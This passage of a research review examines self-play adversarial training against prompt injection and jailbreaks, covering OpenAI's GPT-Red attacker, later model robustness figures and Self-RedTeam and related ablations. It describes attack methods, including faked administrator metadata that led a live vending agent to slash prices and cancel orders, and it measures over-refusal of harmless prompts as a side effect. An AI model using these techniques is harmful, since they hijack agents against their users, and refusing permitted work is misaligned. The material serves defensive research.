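Wallace and colleagues measured how much an untrained attacker gains from seeing the result of each attempt before making the next. With the same number of queries, the attacker achieved a higher attack success rate with this feedback than when it made independent attempts, and the gap grew with the number of queries. The attacker's weights never changed, so the gain came entirely from having more information while writing the attack.

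### One iteration of the training loop

Attacker and defender both start as models that already reason well. Each iteration then has seven steps:

1. Choose a task, including a conversation and a set of files, and a defender to attempt it.
2. Choose the place where the attacker may write, usually a tool result, and a goal that suits it. Give the attacker the information it is allowed to have.
3. Let the attacker test drafts on the defender and submit a final attack. Discard the defender's responses to the drafts.
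4. Check that the attack and the task are valid. An invalid attack gets a reward of 0.
5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue from that point.
6. Calculate the rewards, checking whether the attacker reached its goal and whether the defender finished its task.
7. Update both models by reinforcement learning.

Because of step 3, the defender learns only from the final version of each attack, whether the attacker stopped revising it or ran out of time. An attacker that used its queries well will already have dropped the drafts that the defender could easily resist.

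The checks in step 4 enforce the limits on what the attacker controls. Real attackers can change the text of a web page, but they cannot change how the agent's search tool works or formats its results. Without the checks, GPT-Red could earn rewards for forgeries that no real attacker could produce, and the defender would train against them.

Wallace and colleagues studied the loop in a smaller experiment on direct injections, with an attacker that had no refusal training and a defender from the GPT-5 series. The attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to block one approach and then recovered as the attacker found another. The attacker began with crude attempts to override the system message and only later imitated the defender's chain of thought (the private reasoning it writes before acting).

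The researchers also matched saved versions of the attacker with earlier and later versions of the defender, and later attackers did better against almost every version. This is some evidence against the cycling that Ma and colleagues worried about, in which each side loses the ability to beat old opponents. Defenders trained against a learning attacker also ended up more robust than those trained against a frozen one.

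### Why one defender was not enough

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often suffered mode collapse and settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training the defender at the same time did not by itself prevent this, which is consistent with Tava's finding that updating the defender only delays the loss of variety.

Training against several defenders can reward the attacker for probing its opponent before choosing an attack. Suppose one defender falls only for messages that impersonate an administrator, and another only for text that imitates its own reasoning. If the two appear equally often, an attacker that always uses the same method wins half the time, while one that probes first can win every time. The incentive to probe disappears if one attack works on every defender, so the defenders need to be robust to different attacks.

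Wallace and colleagues tested this with an early version of GPT-Red and nine frozen defenders. After training, they tried the attacks written for each defender on the other eight. Many successful attacks did not transfer, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to particular opponents. Because the defenders were frozen, the variety in attacks came from having several opponents rather than from the defenders learning.

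GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. Its opponents included OpenAI's most robust earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. The paper describes the defenders both as training simultaneously and as a suite of past models, but does not specify how many kept learning in the final run.

The researchers mixed in ordinary training tasks so that GPT-Red would stay good at following instructions and using tools. They give no figure for the total compute, but say it was roughly what OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. They describe the run as the largest documented for safety training.

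### GPT-Red against people and live systems

The main test of GPT-Red uses scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025, in which people wrote injections for a fixed set of agents and goals. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition. The security company Gray Swan led the study, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes. OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios internally, removed the human attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. The scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

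OpenAI reports on its announcement page that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%. Attacker training accounts for only part of the gap. GPT-5.5, which had no such training, did about as well as people when it could not query the defender. It did much better when it could, though not as well as GPT-Red.

GPT-5.1 was also a fairly easy target, because OpenAI had not yet begun training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors. The scenarios were fixed in advance, and Wallace and colleagues point out that people may think of new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

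Another test targeted Vendy, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on, then attacked the live version and achieved all three of its goals. It got Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The attack used fake metadata to make a message appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI reported the weaknesses and says new safeguards are being tested.

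The researchers also compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, which had no attacker training, on ten data-theft tasks against a programming agent. Each attacker had three runs and could carry lessons from one task to the next. They progressed at about the same rate on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones. Attacker training therefore seems to matter most on tasks where a capable general model stalls.

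### How GPT-5.6 learned from the attacks

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red, then used it to generate injections for GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning, which also included ordinary tasks. GPT-5.6 was not a player in the self-play game, and GPT-Red's weights did not change in response to it.

The production system uses self-play to train the attacker, but unlike in Self-RedTeam, the released model trains on the finished attacker's output. Over several releases, the process resembles MART's alternating rounds. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against models up to GPT-5.5, used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, and plans to use more robust models to train stronger attackers.

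Because the attacker is a separate model, as in AdvGame, OpenAI can also keep it private.

The earlier rounds used weaker precursors of GPT-Red. The paper dates their first use in production training to GPT-5.2, while the announcement dates it to GPT-5.3. Both put GPT-5.1 before that, so it is the natural baseline.

### How well GPT-5.6 resists injection

Wallace and colleagues split GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded against a defender model. GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half, and the stronger half became a test. They also kept back one dataset from each broad type of task, and the whole field of agentic programming. These are the main results:

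| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | Resisted more than 50% in every group, and up to 89% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the 2025 competition scenarios, with queries allowed | Less than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Human attacks from the competition | None succeeded, after a person corrected one grading error |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

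The first row has the weakest score but gives the best evidence that the training carries over to unfamiliar attacks. The held-out datasets and the programming tasks test novelty. The stronger half of the attacks tests difficulty more, because it came from the same attacker and the same kinds of task as the weaker half. In the worst group, nearly half of the attacks may still have worked, but the researchers had selected strong attacks for this part of the test. They also note that grading errors and ambiguous tasks keep some scores below 100% for any model.

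The attacker in the second row never trained against GPT-5.6, but it can adapt to the model through its queries. Its result is an average over attempts, while the 84% against GPT-5.1 is a share of scenarios, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The difference matters when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 46% of the time.

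The last row shows the largest improvement, but the conditions favoured a large improvement. The attacks came from a training run that specialised in this class, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from the same family of attackers. The two models are also several releases apart, so other changes in training may have contributed.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 kept its general capabilities and did not become more robust by refusing legitimate requests.

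OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the percentage of attacks that each release resisted in two older sets of known injections. Sol is the most capable version of GPT-5.6, and Terra and Luna are cheaper ones.

| Model | Email and other connected services | Search and developer tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | – |
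| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 91.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100.0 | 94.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.9 | 89.7 |

The steady rise fits OpenAI's account of training each release on stronger attacks, but other things also changed between releases, so the table doesn't show how much of the rise came from that training. Terra did better on the harder set than Sol, the more capable model, so greater capability doesn't guarantee greater robustness.

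### What the training covered less well

Wallace and colleagues state that GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks spread over several turns, and on jailbreaks that seek content OpenAI's policies forbid. The system card's results are consistent with this. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted injection better than GPT-5.5 but did about as well against jailbreaks that adapt over a conversation. Robustness to injection evidently did not bring much robustness to jailbreaks.

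For jailbreaks, OpenAI relied more on measures other than self-play. It used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, and it runs classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, resisted jailbreaks better than earlier models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports high refusal rates on a fixed test set written by attackers such as GPT-Red, with half the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data. The low scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on the same set are harder to interpret, because the attackers had written the prompts to beat earlier models. Astra's improvement on adaptive multi-turn jailbreaks is better evidence, since OpenAI says the attackers in that test were quite different from those used in training.

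### Later models and outside tests

Astra continued the GPT-Red approach. It resisted 99.79% of attacks on OpenAI's internal tests of indirect injection, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It resisted 99.99% of direct injections. OpenAI dropped the two older test sets in the table above because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them.

Gray Swan tested both models with attacks from outside OpenAI, using 1,810 injections from its public arena in 2026 that covered programming, computer use and other tools. It estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

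Astra's lead is smaller here than in OpenAI's own tests. There, the failure rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the same reduction would have cut Gray Swan's 27% to about 2%. The remaining failures may be concentrated in a few scenarios where Astra is still weak, in which case extra attempts elsewhere make little difference. Training on GPT-Red's attacks may also help most against similar attacks. The Astra figure comes from a version with safeguards enabled, so some of the improvement may not come from the model's training.

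Other models in the family can be less robust. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol matched Astra's 99.99% on direct injections but resisted only 97.13% of indirect ones. Its 2.87% failure rate is about 14 times Astra's, if the tests are the same. Indirect injections are the greater concern for agents because agents constantly read text that strangers can write.

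A determined attacker can still get past a defence that very rarely fails. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discussed a test in which about 6,000 attempts to get a secret out of an email agent had failed. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, not a GPT model. Willison concluded that the laboratories' training seems to make injections much harder, but still advised against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage. That many failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 0.05%, and only for attacks like those already tried.

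## Whether a learning attacker gives more robust refusals than a fixed set of attacks

Successive GPT releases resisted more prompt injections, but OpenAI also changed other things between releases. To measure what a learning attacker contributes, researchers have to vary only the attacks. Few experiments come close to this. In most of those that do, the learning attacker produced more robust refusals, though the gain was smaller than the headline figures suggest.

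### What a fair test holds equal

Both defenders should start from the same model, train on the same seeds and get their rewards from the same judge. They also need the same amount of compute and number of training examples, because extra training may lower the attack success rate (ASR) regardless of where the prompts come from.

"Fixed attacks" can mean several things, too. Instead of facing a learning attacker, a defender could train on:

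- plain harmful requests with no disguise
- a saved collection of disguised requests
- new disguises from an attacker whose weights never change

An experiment that compares self-play only with training on plain requests can't show whether the defender gained from seeing disguised requests, from seeing new disguises, or from facing an attacker that learned.

*CoER* (2026), a study of prompt injection, meets many of these conditions. One defender trains on fixed attack templates and another trains alongside a learning attacker, with the same reinforcement-learning settings for both. A single attacker with frozen weights then tests every defender and adapts its injections during each attempt, so the defenders face the same attacker but different text. The researchers repeat the tests with three random seeds but on the same trained models, so the reported spread doesn't include differences between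 training runs.

Many self-play experiments have no control that uses a fixed set of attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, kept the attacker learning in all three of their AdvGRPO ablations.

### Self-RedTeam with and without an attacker

Liu and colleagues made the most detailed comparison for refusals. They trained a defender alone on fixed prompts and compared it with a model trained as both attacker and defender. Both runs used the same starting model, seeds and judge.

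The table shows the ASR on disguised harmful prompts, in per cent. Each cell gives the figure for fixed prompts first, then the one for self-play. Both arms include the extra fine-tuning on the model's earlier answers.

| Starting model | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5 / 53.9 | 19.3 / 17.8 | 32.8 / 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6 / 48.9 | 15.9 / 16.1 | 21.4 / 22.2 |
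| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5 / 37.2 | 8.4 / 6.4 | 10.4 / 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9 / 21.4 | 13.7 / 14.4 | 23.0 / 23.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 43.2 / 24.0 | 26.0 / 22.1 | 45.2 / 39.6 |

Self-play did better on WildJailbreak for all five models, cutting the attack success rate by 14% to 44% compared with fixed prompts. On HarmBench it did better for three models and very slightly worse for two. On DAN it made almost no difference except for the abliterated Llama, which started without safety training and gained the most overall.

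The extra fine-tuning seems to remove much of self-play's advantage for ordinary models. Without it, the 7B Qwen model had a lower attack success rate (ASR) after self-play than after fixed training, at 31.8% compared with 59.4% on WildJailbreak and 5.8% compared with 12.4% on DAN. The ordinary Llama model's ASR was also lower after self-play on WildJailbreak (14.0% compared with 34.5%), but it was higher on DAN (24.6% compared with 19.7%).

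A likely reason is that this fine-tuning pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour. Developers would still want the fine-tuning, because the 7B Qwen model's win rate on AlpacaEval was 20.7% after self-play alone and 34.9% with it. The smaller advantage in the table is therefore more relevant to a model people would use. Some of the larger advantage may also come from general caution, since the Llama model without the fine-tuning answered fewer disguised harmless requests after self-play than after fixed training.

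### Two headline figures

According to its published abstract, Self-RedTeam improves the safety of ordinary chat models by up to 95%. Reductions in harmful responses of that size occur on undisguised requests. The ordinary Llama model gave harmful responses to 6.3% of WildGuardTest's plain harmful requests before training and to 0.3% afterwards. But the Llama defender that trained alone also reached 0.3%, so this improvement did not require a learning attacker.

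On WildJailbreak's disguised requests, self-play reduced the same model's attack success rate from 67.5% to 21.4%. Training on a fixed set of attacks reduced it to 25.9%, about nine-tenths of the improvement from self-play.

In an earlier abstract, Liu and colleagues reported a 65.5% gain in robustness over fixed training on WildJailbreak. This matches a fall in ASR from 69.5% to 24.0% on the abliterated Llama, but only the self-play model in that comparison had the extra fine-tuning. Self-play cuts the ASR by 44% (from 43.2% to 24.0%) when both models have the fine-tuning, and by 23% (from 69.5% to 53.6%) when neither does.

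### What else differed between the two arms

Self-play trains on 50% more texts, but the extra texts are all attacks that the model writes as the attacker, and the defender answers the same number of prompts in both arms. Because the extra texts also change the shared weights, a careful control would still give the fixed-attack arm more training.

The content of the prompts probably matters more. Liu and colleagues describe the fixed arm as training on static attacks, but according to their appendix the seeds are all plain requests, and only the attacker adds disguises. The defender in the fixed arm therefore seems to have trained on no disguised requests, while in the self-play arm half the prompts went through the attacker. If so, the experiment mainly compares training with and without disguises, and most of the tests use disguised prompts.

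Training on a fixed set of disguised prompts might have worked just as well as self-play. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, a model trained this way complied with only 1.7% of disguised harmful requests, while the self-play models in the table failed on 21% to 54% of those in WildJailbreak. The two results are not directly comparable, because the models and training methods differ and the fixed prompts came from the same process as the test prompts. They still suggest that training on fixed prompts, the missing control, would have been a strong baseline.

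Both models were trained using seed prompts from WildJailbreak, but only the self-play model trained on disguised versions of them, which may resemble the benchmark's test prompts. This could be why self-play's advantage is most consistent on WildJailbreak. The advantage mostly disappears on DAN, whose prompts come from a different source.

Chance could also explain the smaller gaps. The abliterated Llama's ASR on WildJailbreak had a reported spread of ±8.1 percentage points across checkpoints, while the gaps were 7.7 points for the 7B Qwen model and 4.5 for the ordinary Llama. But self-play did better on all five models. If it had no real effect and the five results were independent, that would happen about once in 32 experiments.

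### OpenAI's frozen attackers

Wallace and colleagues ran an experiment that is better at isolating what learning adds. They trained copies of a smaller GPT-5-series model to resist direct prompt injections, using three kinds of attacker:

1. a frozen model with instructions to write attacks
2. a frozen model that could also test its drafts on the defender and revise them
3. an attacker that kept learning through self-play

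All three attackers write new prompts, so the defender never trains on a saved list. The second attacker can also adapt its attacks as the defender improves, although its own weights stay the same. Any advantage the third has over the second should come mainly from what it learned.

On held-out injection tests, the defenders that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust. This is good evidence that a learning attacker is useful even when the alternative is a frozen attacker that is adaptive. The rewards in these tasks also came from programs that check whether the defender broke a rule, so errors by a judge model are less likely to have affected the results.

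The paper plots the results but doesn't report the size of the gap or whether the three arms had equal compute, and training an attacker takes more compute than prompting one. No arm used a fixed dataset. Resisting an instruction that conflicts with a system message is also a different skill from refusing a harmful request, so the result may not carry over fully to jailbreaks.

Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against a fixed defender. These attackers did well against that defender but worse against others. Training against a changing defender therefore seems to give the attacker more general skills, which would also make its attacks more useful for training the defender.

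### A comparison with matched budgets

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) matched both the budget and the number of samples. Its defender is a classifier that screens prompts before they reach a chat model, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence about how a chat model learns to refuse.

The attacker is also unusual because its language model is never trained. Instead, the system changes a list of about 200 strategies for disguising a request. It collects some from public websites, combines and alters others, and keeps a new one only if it works often enough against a test model. When an attack fails, the attacker adds another strategy to those already applied. It keeps a table of which strategies tend to work after which others and updates the table after each attempt.

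For each training prompt, harmful or harmless, the attacker tries a limited number of disguises on the current classifier. It keeps the first one that causes a mistake, or the last one if none does. If x is the original prompt, x̃ the disguised version and y the correct label, the classifier then minimises

L = −log p(y | x̃) − λ · log p(y | x)

where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label and λ is 1. The first term teaches it to see through the disguise, and the second stops it from getting worse on plain prompts.

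The classifier caught 95.0% of harmful prompts on average after training against the evolving attacker, compared with 89.6% after training on a fixed dataset, and 90.3% and 92.5% after training against two fixed attackers. Training against the evolving attacker cut the share of missed prompts by about half compared with the fixed dataset, and by a third compared with the better fixed attacker.

The comparison matched the number of samples, so a larger training set can't explain the gap. In this respect, it is stronger evidence than the Self-RedTeam ablation. But the attacker also collected strategies from websites, which brought in knowledge from outside the game. A fixed dataset built from the same up-to-date list of strategies might have closed some of the gap, even if none of its examples were chosen in response to the classifier's mistakes.

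### How long the defender keeps improving

If the attacker's learning matters, later rounds should keep producing better defenders. In OpenAI's experiment, robustness on the held-out tests rose fairly steadily during self-play. *FORK* (2026), which trains attackers and a guardrail in turn, reports that gains leveled off earlier.

The researchers saved the guardrail after each of its four updates and tested every version against all four versions of the attacker. The average attack success rate was 51.0% before training, 36.5% after the first update and 32.7% after the second. It then stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%, so the last two updates did not lower it further.

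Each time the attacker trained again, its attack success rate against the latest guardrail rose slightly, by 1.6, 4.7 and 1.6 percentage points. The tests used only 65 pairs of tasks, so each rise reflects a few cases. The guardrail had also trained on those pairs, so the plateau may look different on new tasks.

The attacker from the third update was the strongest against the first three versions of the guardrail. An older attacker was the strongest against the fourth version, and the newest was the strongest only against the last version. A defender trained only on the latest attacker's prompts would therefore have missed some of the most effective attacks. By contrast, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found that later attackers did better against nearly every defender. Their attacker had far more compute, which may explain the difference.

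### Measurements by other teams

Three other teams have tested Self-RedTeam models on the same benchmarks. The next table gives the ASR (in per cent) of the 7B Qwen model before and after Self-RedTeam training, as reported in the papers that introduced each method.

| Paper | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 86.4 → 48.9 | 39.0 → 22.2 |
| ABS | 89.7 → 72.6 | 61.3 → 42.3 |
| AdvGame | 69.6 → 41.1 | 36.3 → 36.3 |
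| MAGIC | 70.1 → 44.2 | 32.7 → 32.3 |

All four teams found a lower ASR on WildJailbreak after training. On DAN, two of the three outside teams found practically no improvement.

La Malfa and colleagues, who introduced ABS, measured nearly twice the original paper's ASR on DAN after training. Their ASR for the untrained model was also much higher, which again suggests that the test settings differed. In their tests, training reduced ASR on DAN by a relative 31%, compared with 43% in the original paper. On WildJailbreak, the relative reductions were 19% and 43%.

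On StrongREJECT, Liu and colleagues found that the training raised the 7B model's rate of safe responses from 92.0% to 97.9%, while La Malfa and colleagues found that it lowered the rate from 47.0% to 37.1%. Results on HarmBench were more consistent. Liu and colleagues reported a relative cut of 42%, La Malfa and colleagues 33%, and Paulus and colleagues, who developed AdvGame, 47%.

These tests support the claim that Self-RedTeam makes the model safer against several kinds of disguised request. They do not replicate its advantage over fixed attacks, because none of the outside teams trained a fixed-attack version for comparison. The teams were also comparing Self-RedTeam with their own methods, which they had a reason to tune more carefully.

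### Defences that train without attack prompts

Some alternatives to self-play don't use written attacks. Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with two that act on internal activations, latent adversarial training and CircuitBreaker (representation rerouting). The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Starting model | Training | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Self-RedTeam | 19.2 | 13.8 | 21.3 |
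| Llama 3.1 8B | Latent adversarial training | 13.8 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CircuitBreaker | 31.2 | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | 48.4 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Latent adversarial training | 22.8 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CircuitBreaker | 86.5 | 28.9 | 36.3 |

Latent adversarial training had the lowest attack success rate throughout, but the resulting Llama model answered almost none of XSTest's harmless prompts, so its low rate is weak evidence that it can recognise an attack.

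On Llama, CircuitBreaker did better than self-play on HarmBench and much better on DAN, while answering about as many harmless XSTest prompts. On Qwen it had almost no effect. Liu and colleagues see a practical advantage in self-play because it worked on both model families with the same settings, while the other two methods depend on details such as which layers of the model to modify.

However, Wang and colleagues got very different results for CircuitBreaker on a 7B Qwen2.5 model. CircuitBreaker cut the attack success rate of DAN prompts from 92.4% to 4.2%, and its average over six attack methods was 8.0%, compared with 2.0% for their own Safety Self-Play. If a baseline can look useless in one paper and strong in another, beating it is weak evidence that the learning attacker made the difference. The methods Wang and colleagues compare also differ in much more than the source of their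 attacks, although they present their results as a win over training on static data.

### Attackers that move second

Most of the figures so far come from prompts that predate the defender. HarmBench's disguised test, as Liu and colleagues use it, has 1,500 saved attacks from 15 methods, and the tuned ones were tuned against 22 other models. A defender may resist such prompts simply because they exploit other models' weaknesses.

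Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that defences must be tested against attacks tuned to them, since a real attacker can study a defence before choosing a method. They used gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, random search and human attackers to get past 12 published defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Wallace and colleagues cite this work to warn that training on a limited dataset can teach a model particular attack patterns and leave it vulnerable to an attacker that adapts.

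A defender that has memorised a fixed set of attacks will pass a test made of similar prompts, and only an attacker that looks for what the set left out will reveal the defender's weaknesses. Self-play trains the defender against that kind of attacker, so its advantage over training on a fixed set should be larger in adaptive tests than in fixed ones.

Liu and colleagues tested their self-play models with PAIR, AutoDAN and X-Teaming, but compared them only with the untrained models, not with models trained on a fixed set of attacks. The results therefore cannot confirm the prediction that a learning attacker gives more robust refusals. Self-play cut PAIR's success rate by 39–50%, depending on the model, and AutoDAN's by 13–39%, but both attacks still sometimes succeeded.

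X-Teaming's multi-turn attacks were much harder to stop. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the attacker, they still succeeded after self-play 80% of the time against the 7B model and 66% of the time against the 14B model. Self-RedTeam trains only on single exchanges, so its defender gets no practice against attacks that develop over several turns.

Outside tests again found smaller gains against some attacks. Paulus and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam cut PAIR's success rate against the 7B Qwen model by 17%, compared with 39% in the original paper. Wen and colleagues, who developed MAGIC, also found only a small drop in X-Teaming's success rate. But in Paulus and colleagues' tests, the success rate of GCG, the gradient-based search, fell by 62%. Self-RedTeam never trained on the nonsense strings that GCG produces, so some of what it learned carries over to unfamiliar attacks.

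The most discouraging result for self-play comes from Qi and colleagues, who ran DARWIN's attacker against the released defenders from MAGIC and LifelongSA. These defenders had trained against evolving attackers, but DARWIN's attacker succeeded more than 92% of the time against each one. When Wen and colleagues tested MAGIC's defender themselves, it failed on 19.8% of WildJailbreak's disguised requests and 4.3% of DAN's.

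Part of the gap comes from the number of attempts. A benchmark prompt gets one try, while DARWIN's attacker can chain up to three of its 200 strategies, which gives about eight million possible sequences, and chooses the next one after seeing why the last attempt failed. The same attacker also succeeded over 90% of the time against GPT-5.5 and nearly always against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the defenders from MAGIC and LifelongSA were not unusually weak. Qi and colleagues' test did not include a chat model trained on fixed attacks from the same starting point, which might have failed just as often or after fewer attempts.

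## Effects on over-refusal and general usefulness

A defender can lower its attack success rate (ASR) by refusing more requests. Gains in robustness are much less useful if the defender also refuses harmless requests or answers them worse. Most self-play methods include some safeguard against this, with mixed success.

### Why harmful prompts alone teach refusal

If every training prompt is harmful, refusing is always a good move, and only the KL penalty keeps the defender from refusing everything.

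Including harmless seeds in training penalizes a defender for refusing everything. Let q be the share of prompts that are harmless and f the amount at stake for refusing or answering correctly. Under Self-RedTeam's rewards, a defender that refuses everything receives 2fq less on average than one that refuses only harmful prompts. With no harmless prompts, the difference is zero.

Even when training includes harmless prompts, the defender can score well by refusing anything that looks disguised if all the harmless prompts are plain and all the disguised ones are harmful. AdvGRPO's training allows this shortcut because its attacker disguises only harmful goals. Bullwinkel and colleagues monitored the defender's helpfulness on harmless requests to keep it high during training, and they report that the defender stayed generally useful. But helpfulness on plain requests doesn't measure whether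 the defender refuses harmless requests that look disguised.

To discourage over-refusal, Self-RedTeam and AdvGame have the attacker disguise harmless seed prompts as well as harmful ones. If the defender becomes too suspicious, the attacker can more easily make it refuse harmless requests, and the defender loses more reward.

In OpenAI's prompt-injection training, the agent earns a reward only if it finishes the user's task, so refusing earns nothing.

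### What Self-RedTeam did to harmless requests

The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts the model complied with before and after Self-RedTeam training that included the extra fine-tuning on the model's earlier answers. WildJailbreak's harmless prompts are structured like jailbreaks, while XSTest's are plain questions that resemble harmful ones.

| Starting model | WildJailbreak | XSTest |
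|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.2 → 96.6 | 87.2 → 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.2 → 97.9 | 94.8 → 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.2 → 96.9 | 95.6 → 96.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.4 → 93.6 | 92.4 → 94.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 99.2 → 80.6 | 98.8 → 92.0 |

Self-play made the Qwen models only slightly more likely to refuse harmless prompts. The 14B model wrongly refused about eight of WildJailbreak's 250 harmless prompts after training, up from about two. The increase was much larger for the abliterated Llama, perhaps because it no longer had its original refusal behaviour and had to learn from the game which prompts to refuse. Its result also varied between checkpoints, with a reported spread of ±7.1 percentage points.

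Liu and colleagues also measured compliance on WildJailbreak for other versions of the training:

| Starting model | Fixed prompts | Self-play | Self-play without private reasoning | Fixed prompts, with fine-tuning | Self-play, with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96.5 | 94.8 | 89.2 | 98.5 | 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.5 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.3 | 95.5 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 96.9 |
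| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.2 | 85.2 | 52.8 | 94.1 | 93.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 94.4 | 91.8 | 47.0 | 89.4 | 80.6 |

Training on fixed prompts led to fewer wrongful refusals than self-play for every model, with or without the fine-tuning. The defender trained on fixed prompts seems to have seen no disguised ones, so it would not have learned to treat a disguise as a warning sign. The self-play defender saw both harmful and harmless disguised prompts, and the harmless ones evidently did not fully offset the caution it learned from the harmful ones. This may be partly because the attacker's instructions for harmless seeds did not fit the rewards well.

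For the 14B model with fine-tuning, self-play lowered the ASR on WildJailbreak by 13.3 percentage points compared with fixed prompts, and it lowered benign compliance by 1.9 points. If a service received 1,000 disguised requests and 100 of them were harmful, self-play would prevent about 13 harmful responses and cause about 17 additional wrongful refusals. If fewer of the 1,000 requests were harmful, it would prevent fewer harmful responses and cause more wrongful refusals.

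### Private reasoning helped Llama most

Without private reasoning, the ordinary Llama model answered only 52.8% of the disguised harmless prompts. Its ASR on the disguised harmful prompts was 2.4%, which would look excellent in an evaluation that measured only safety.

Liu and colleagues compare the 52.8% with their full method's 93.6%, but the full method also includes the extra fine-tuning. The self-play version with reasoning and no fine-tuning reached 85.2%, so reasoning accounts for about 32 points of the difference.

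Private reasoning lets a model interpret a complicated prompt before it starts refusing or complying. This doesn't explain why Qwen did nearly as well without it. Reasoning raised compliance by 5.6 points on the 3B Qwen model and 0.7 on the 14B, and lowered it by 1.2 on the 7B. Reasoning may help Llama more because Llama has a stronger tendency to over-refuse.

### Mixed-in ordinary data and the quality of answers

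A defender can answer every harmless request and still answer badly. The next table shows percentage scores for the 14B Qwen model on two tests of general usefulness, AlpacaEval and IFEval. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions about, for example, length, format or keywords.

| Training | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.91 | 80.4 |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 37.73 | 79.9 |
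| Fixed prompts | 22.51 | 68.5 |
| Self-play | 20.99 | 69.1 |
| Fixed prompts, with fine-tuning | 35.50 | 74.6 |
| Self-play, with fine-tuning | 38.09 | 74.3 |

Without the fine-tuning, self-play cut the AlpacaEval win rate from 36.91% to 20.99%. The learning attacker does not seem to be the cause, because training on fixed prompts lowered the win rate almost as much. Self-play without private reasoning did not lower it. The loss came with the reasoning format, probably because the rewards trained the model to use that format and avoid harm, but not to write full answers in it.

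Fine-tuning on examples with full answers in the right format brought the win rate back to 38.09% but recovered only about half of the loss on IFEval. The other ordinary models also finished 6 to 9 points below their original IFEval scores. Liu and colleagues describe the loss of capability as minimal. That is fair for MMLU, where scores moved by less than half a point, but it understates the decline in following detailed instructions.

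The fine-tuning also raised compliance with disguised harmless requests on all four ordinary models. It made the abliterated Llama more cautious towards both harmless and harmful requests. That model's compliance with the disguised harmless requests fell from 91.8% to 80.6%, and the attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 53.6% to 24.0%.

Other teams found larger losses in some skills. La Malfa and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam on 300 common-sense questions. The 3B model's score fell from 69.9% to 50.3% and the 7B model's from 86% to 75%, while the 14B model's fell by only about a point. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* reports that the 7B model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 89.8% to 80.0%.

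Liu and colleagues found no change on ARC-Challenge, but their untrained 7B model scored only 52.6%, so the two teams must have run or scored the test differently. Some of the losses may come from answers in the wrong format rather than from forgotten science, though format errors still matter to users.

### The conflict over XSTest

Three teams measured how Self-RedTeam affects Qwen's compliance on XSTest, and they disagree about the direction. The figures are percentages before and after training.

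| Tested by | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
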